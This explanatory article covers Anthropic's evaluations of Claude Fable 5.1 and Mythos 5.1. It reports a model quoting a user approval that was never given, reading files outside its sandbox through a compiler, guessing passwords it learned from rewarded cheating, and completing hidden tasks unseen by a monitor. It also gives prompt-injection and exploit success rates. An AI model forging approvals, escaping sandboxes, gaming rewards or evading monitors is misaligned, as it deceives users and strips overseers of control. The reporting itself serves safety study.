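The cybersecurity results were stronger. In one test, Mythos 5.1 turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences, so it does not show that the model could break into an ordinary user's computer. Anthropic placed the model in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers because it had not seen the model develop new kinds of attack. The LessWrong reviewer thought the model probably belonged in the higher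 tier.

They also disagreed about propaganda. Anthropic had a version of the model without its usual training against harm run a social media campaign to discourage people from voting. It scored 29.5 out of 32, up from 24 for the equivalent version of Mythos 5. This was within the range for Anthropic's higher tier of manipulation risk, but the company called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the score was close to the maximum. The reviewer argued that Anthropic should treat the model as in that tier until a better test shows otherwise. That seems the more cautious response to a near-maximum score, although Anthropic is right that fooling simulated people is not the same as fooling real ones.

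As a safeguard, classifiers pass suspicious requests from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8, but the older model was easier to fool with prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a file. Gray Swan trained an especially strong automated attacker for coding tasks, and 56.87% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. Every success came when Opus 4.8 had taken over, and no attack worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Extra protection that checks incoming material for hidden instructions cut the success rate to 12.80%.

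### What Anthropic found about alignment

Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users want. In Anthropic's main alignment test, another AI model placed Mythos 5.1 in difficult simulated situations over about 4,100 sessions, and a judge model scored its behaviour. Overall, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. It was more willing than Opus 5 to help with misuse and to believe claims of permission it could not check, but it ignored explicit restrictions less often.

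The investigator and the judge both came from the Mythos 5 generation. The LessWrong reviewer considered this a basic limitation, because any automated audit will miss problems its own models fail to recognise.

Anthropic also monitored how its staff used the model before release. In fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked, the model got around restrictions to finish a task. In one case, the model needed a user's explicit approval to delete something, and it quoted an approval the user had never written. Even at that rate, a model that handles millions of requests could get around restrictions regularly.

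An outside tester found another problem. The tester had put the model in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems, but let it send code to a compiler outside. In one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. The tester then found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident low severity because the model did not hide what it had done or change anything outside the test, but acknowledged that its own evaluations had not caught it.

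Some of this behaviour may have come from training. Anthropic found that certain exercises showed the model a login screen without giving it a password and rewarded it for guessing one. In a later test with similar screens, every Claude model tried to guess the login details every time. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 made more serious attempts to break into the system. Anthropic checked all its computer-use exercises and found that around half either rewarded cheating or made it possible. It removed that half from future training, too late to affect Fable 5.1.

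The model was also better than most of its predecessors at acting undetected. In a test called LinuxArena, a model tries to complete a hidden task while another AI watches. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time when it answered without reasoning first, and 13.9% with reasoning. Mythos Preview had succeeded 15% of the time in both settings, but against an older monitor. Anthropic considered this weak evidence that the new model would be harder to monitor.

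Anthropic rated the overall risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models as "low". Before August it had rated the risk "very low", and it changed the rating because of the incidents in cybersecurity tests, not because of anything it found in Fable 5.1.

### Fable 5.1 after Fable 5.2

At its release, Fable 5.1 was the most capable AI model available to the public "by a healthy margin", according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by the time the review appeared, and the reviewer was not yet ready to compare the two models. Anthropic therefore launched first, as July's rumours suggested it wanted to, but there is no evidence that it chose the date for that reason.

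In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which replaced Fable 5.1 as its leading public model. Fable 5.1 had scored 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects, using tools such as web search. Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports 74.2% for the new model. Fable 5.1 remains available to customers who have built software around it, and AWS has said it will not retire the model from Bedrock before 1 September 2027.
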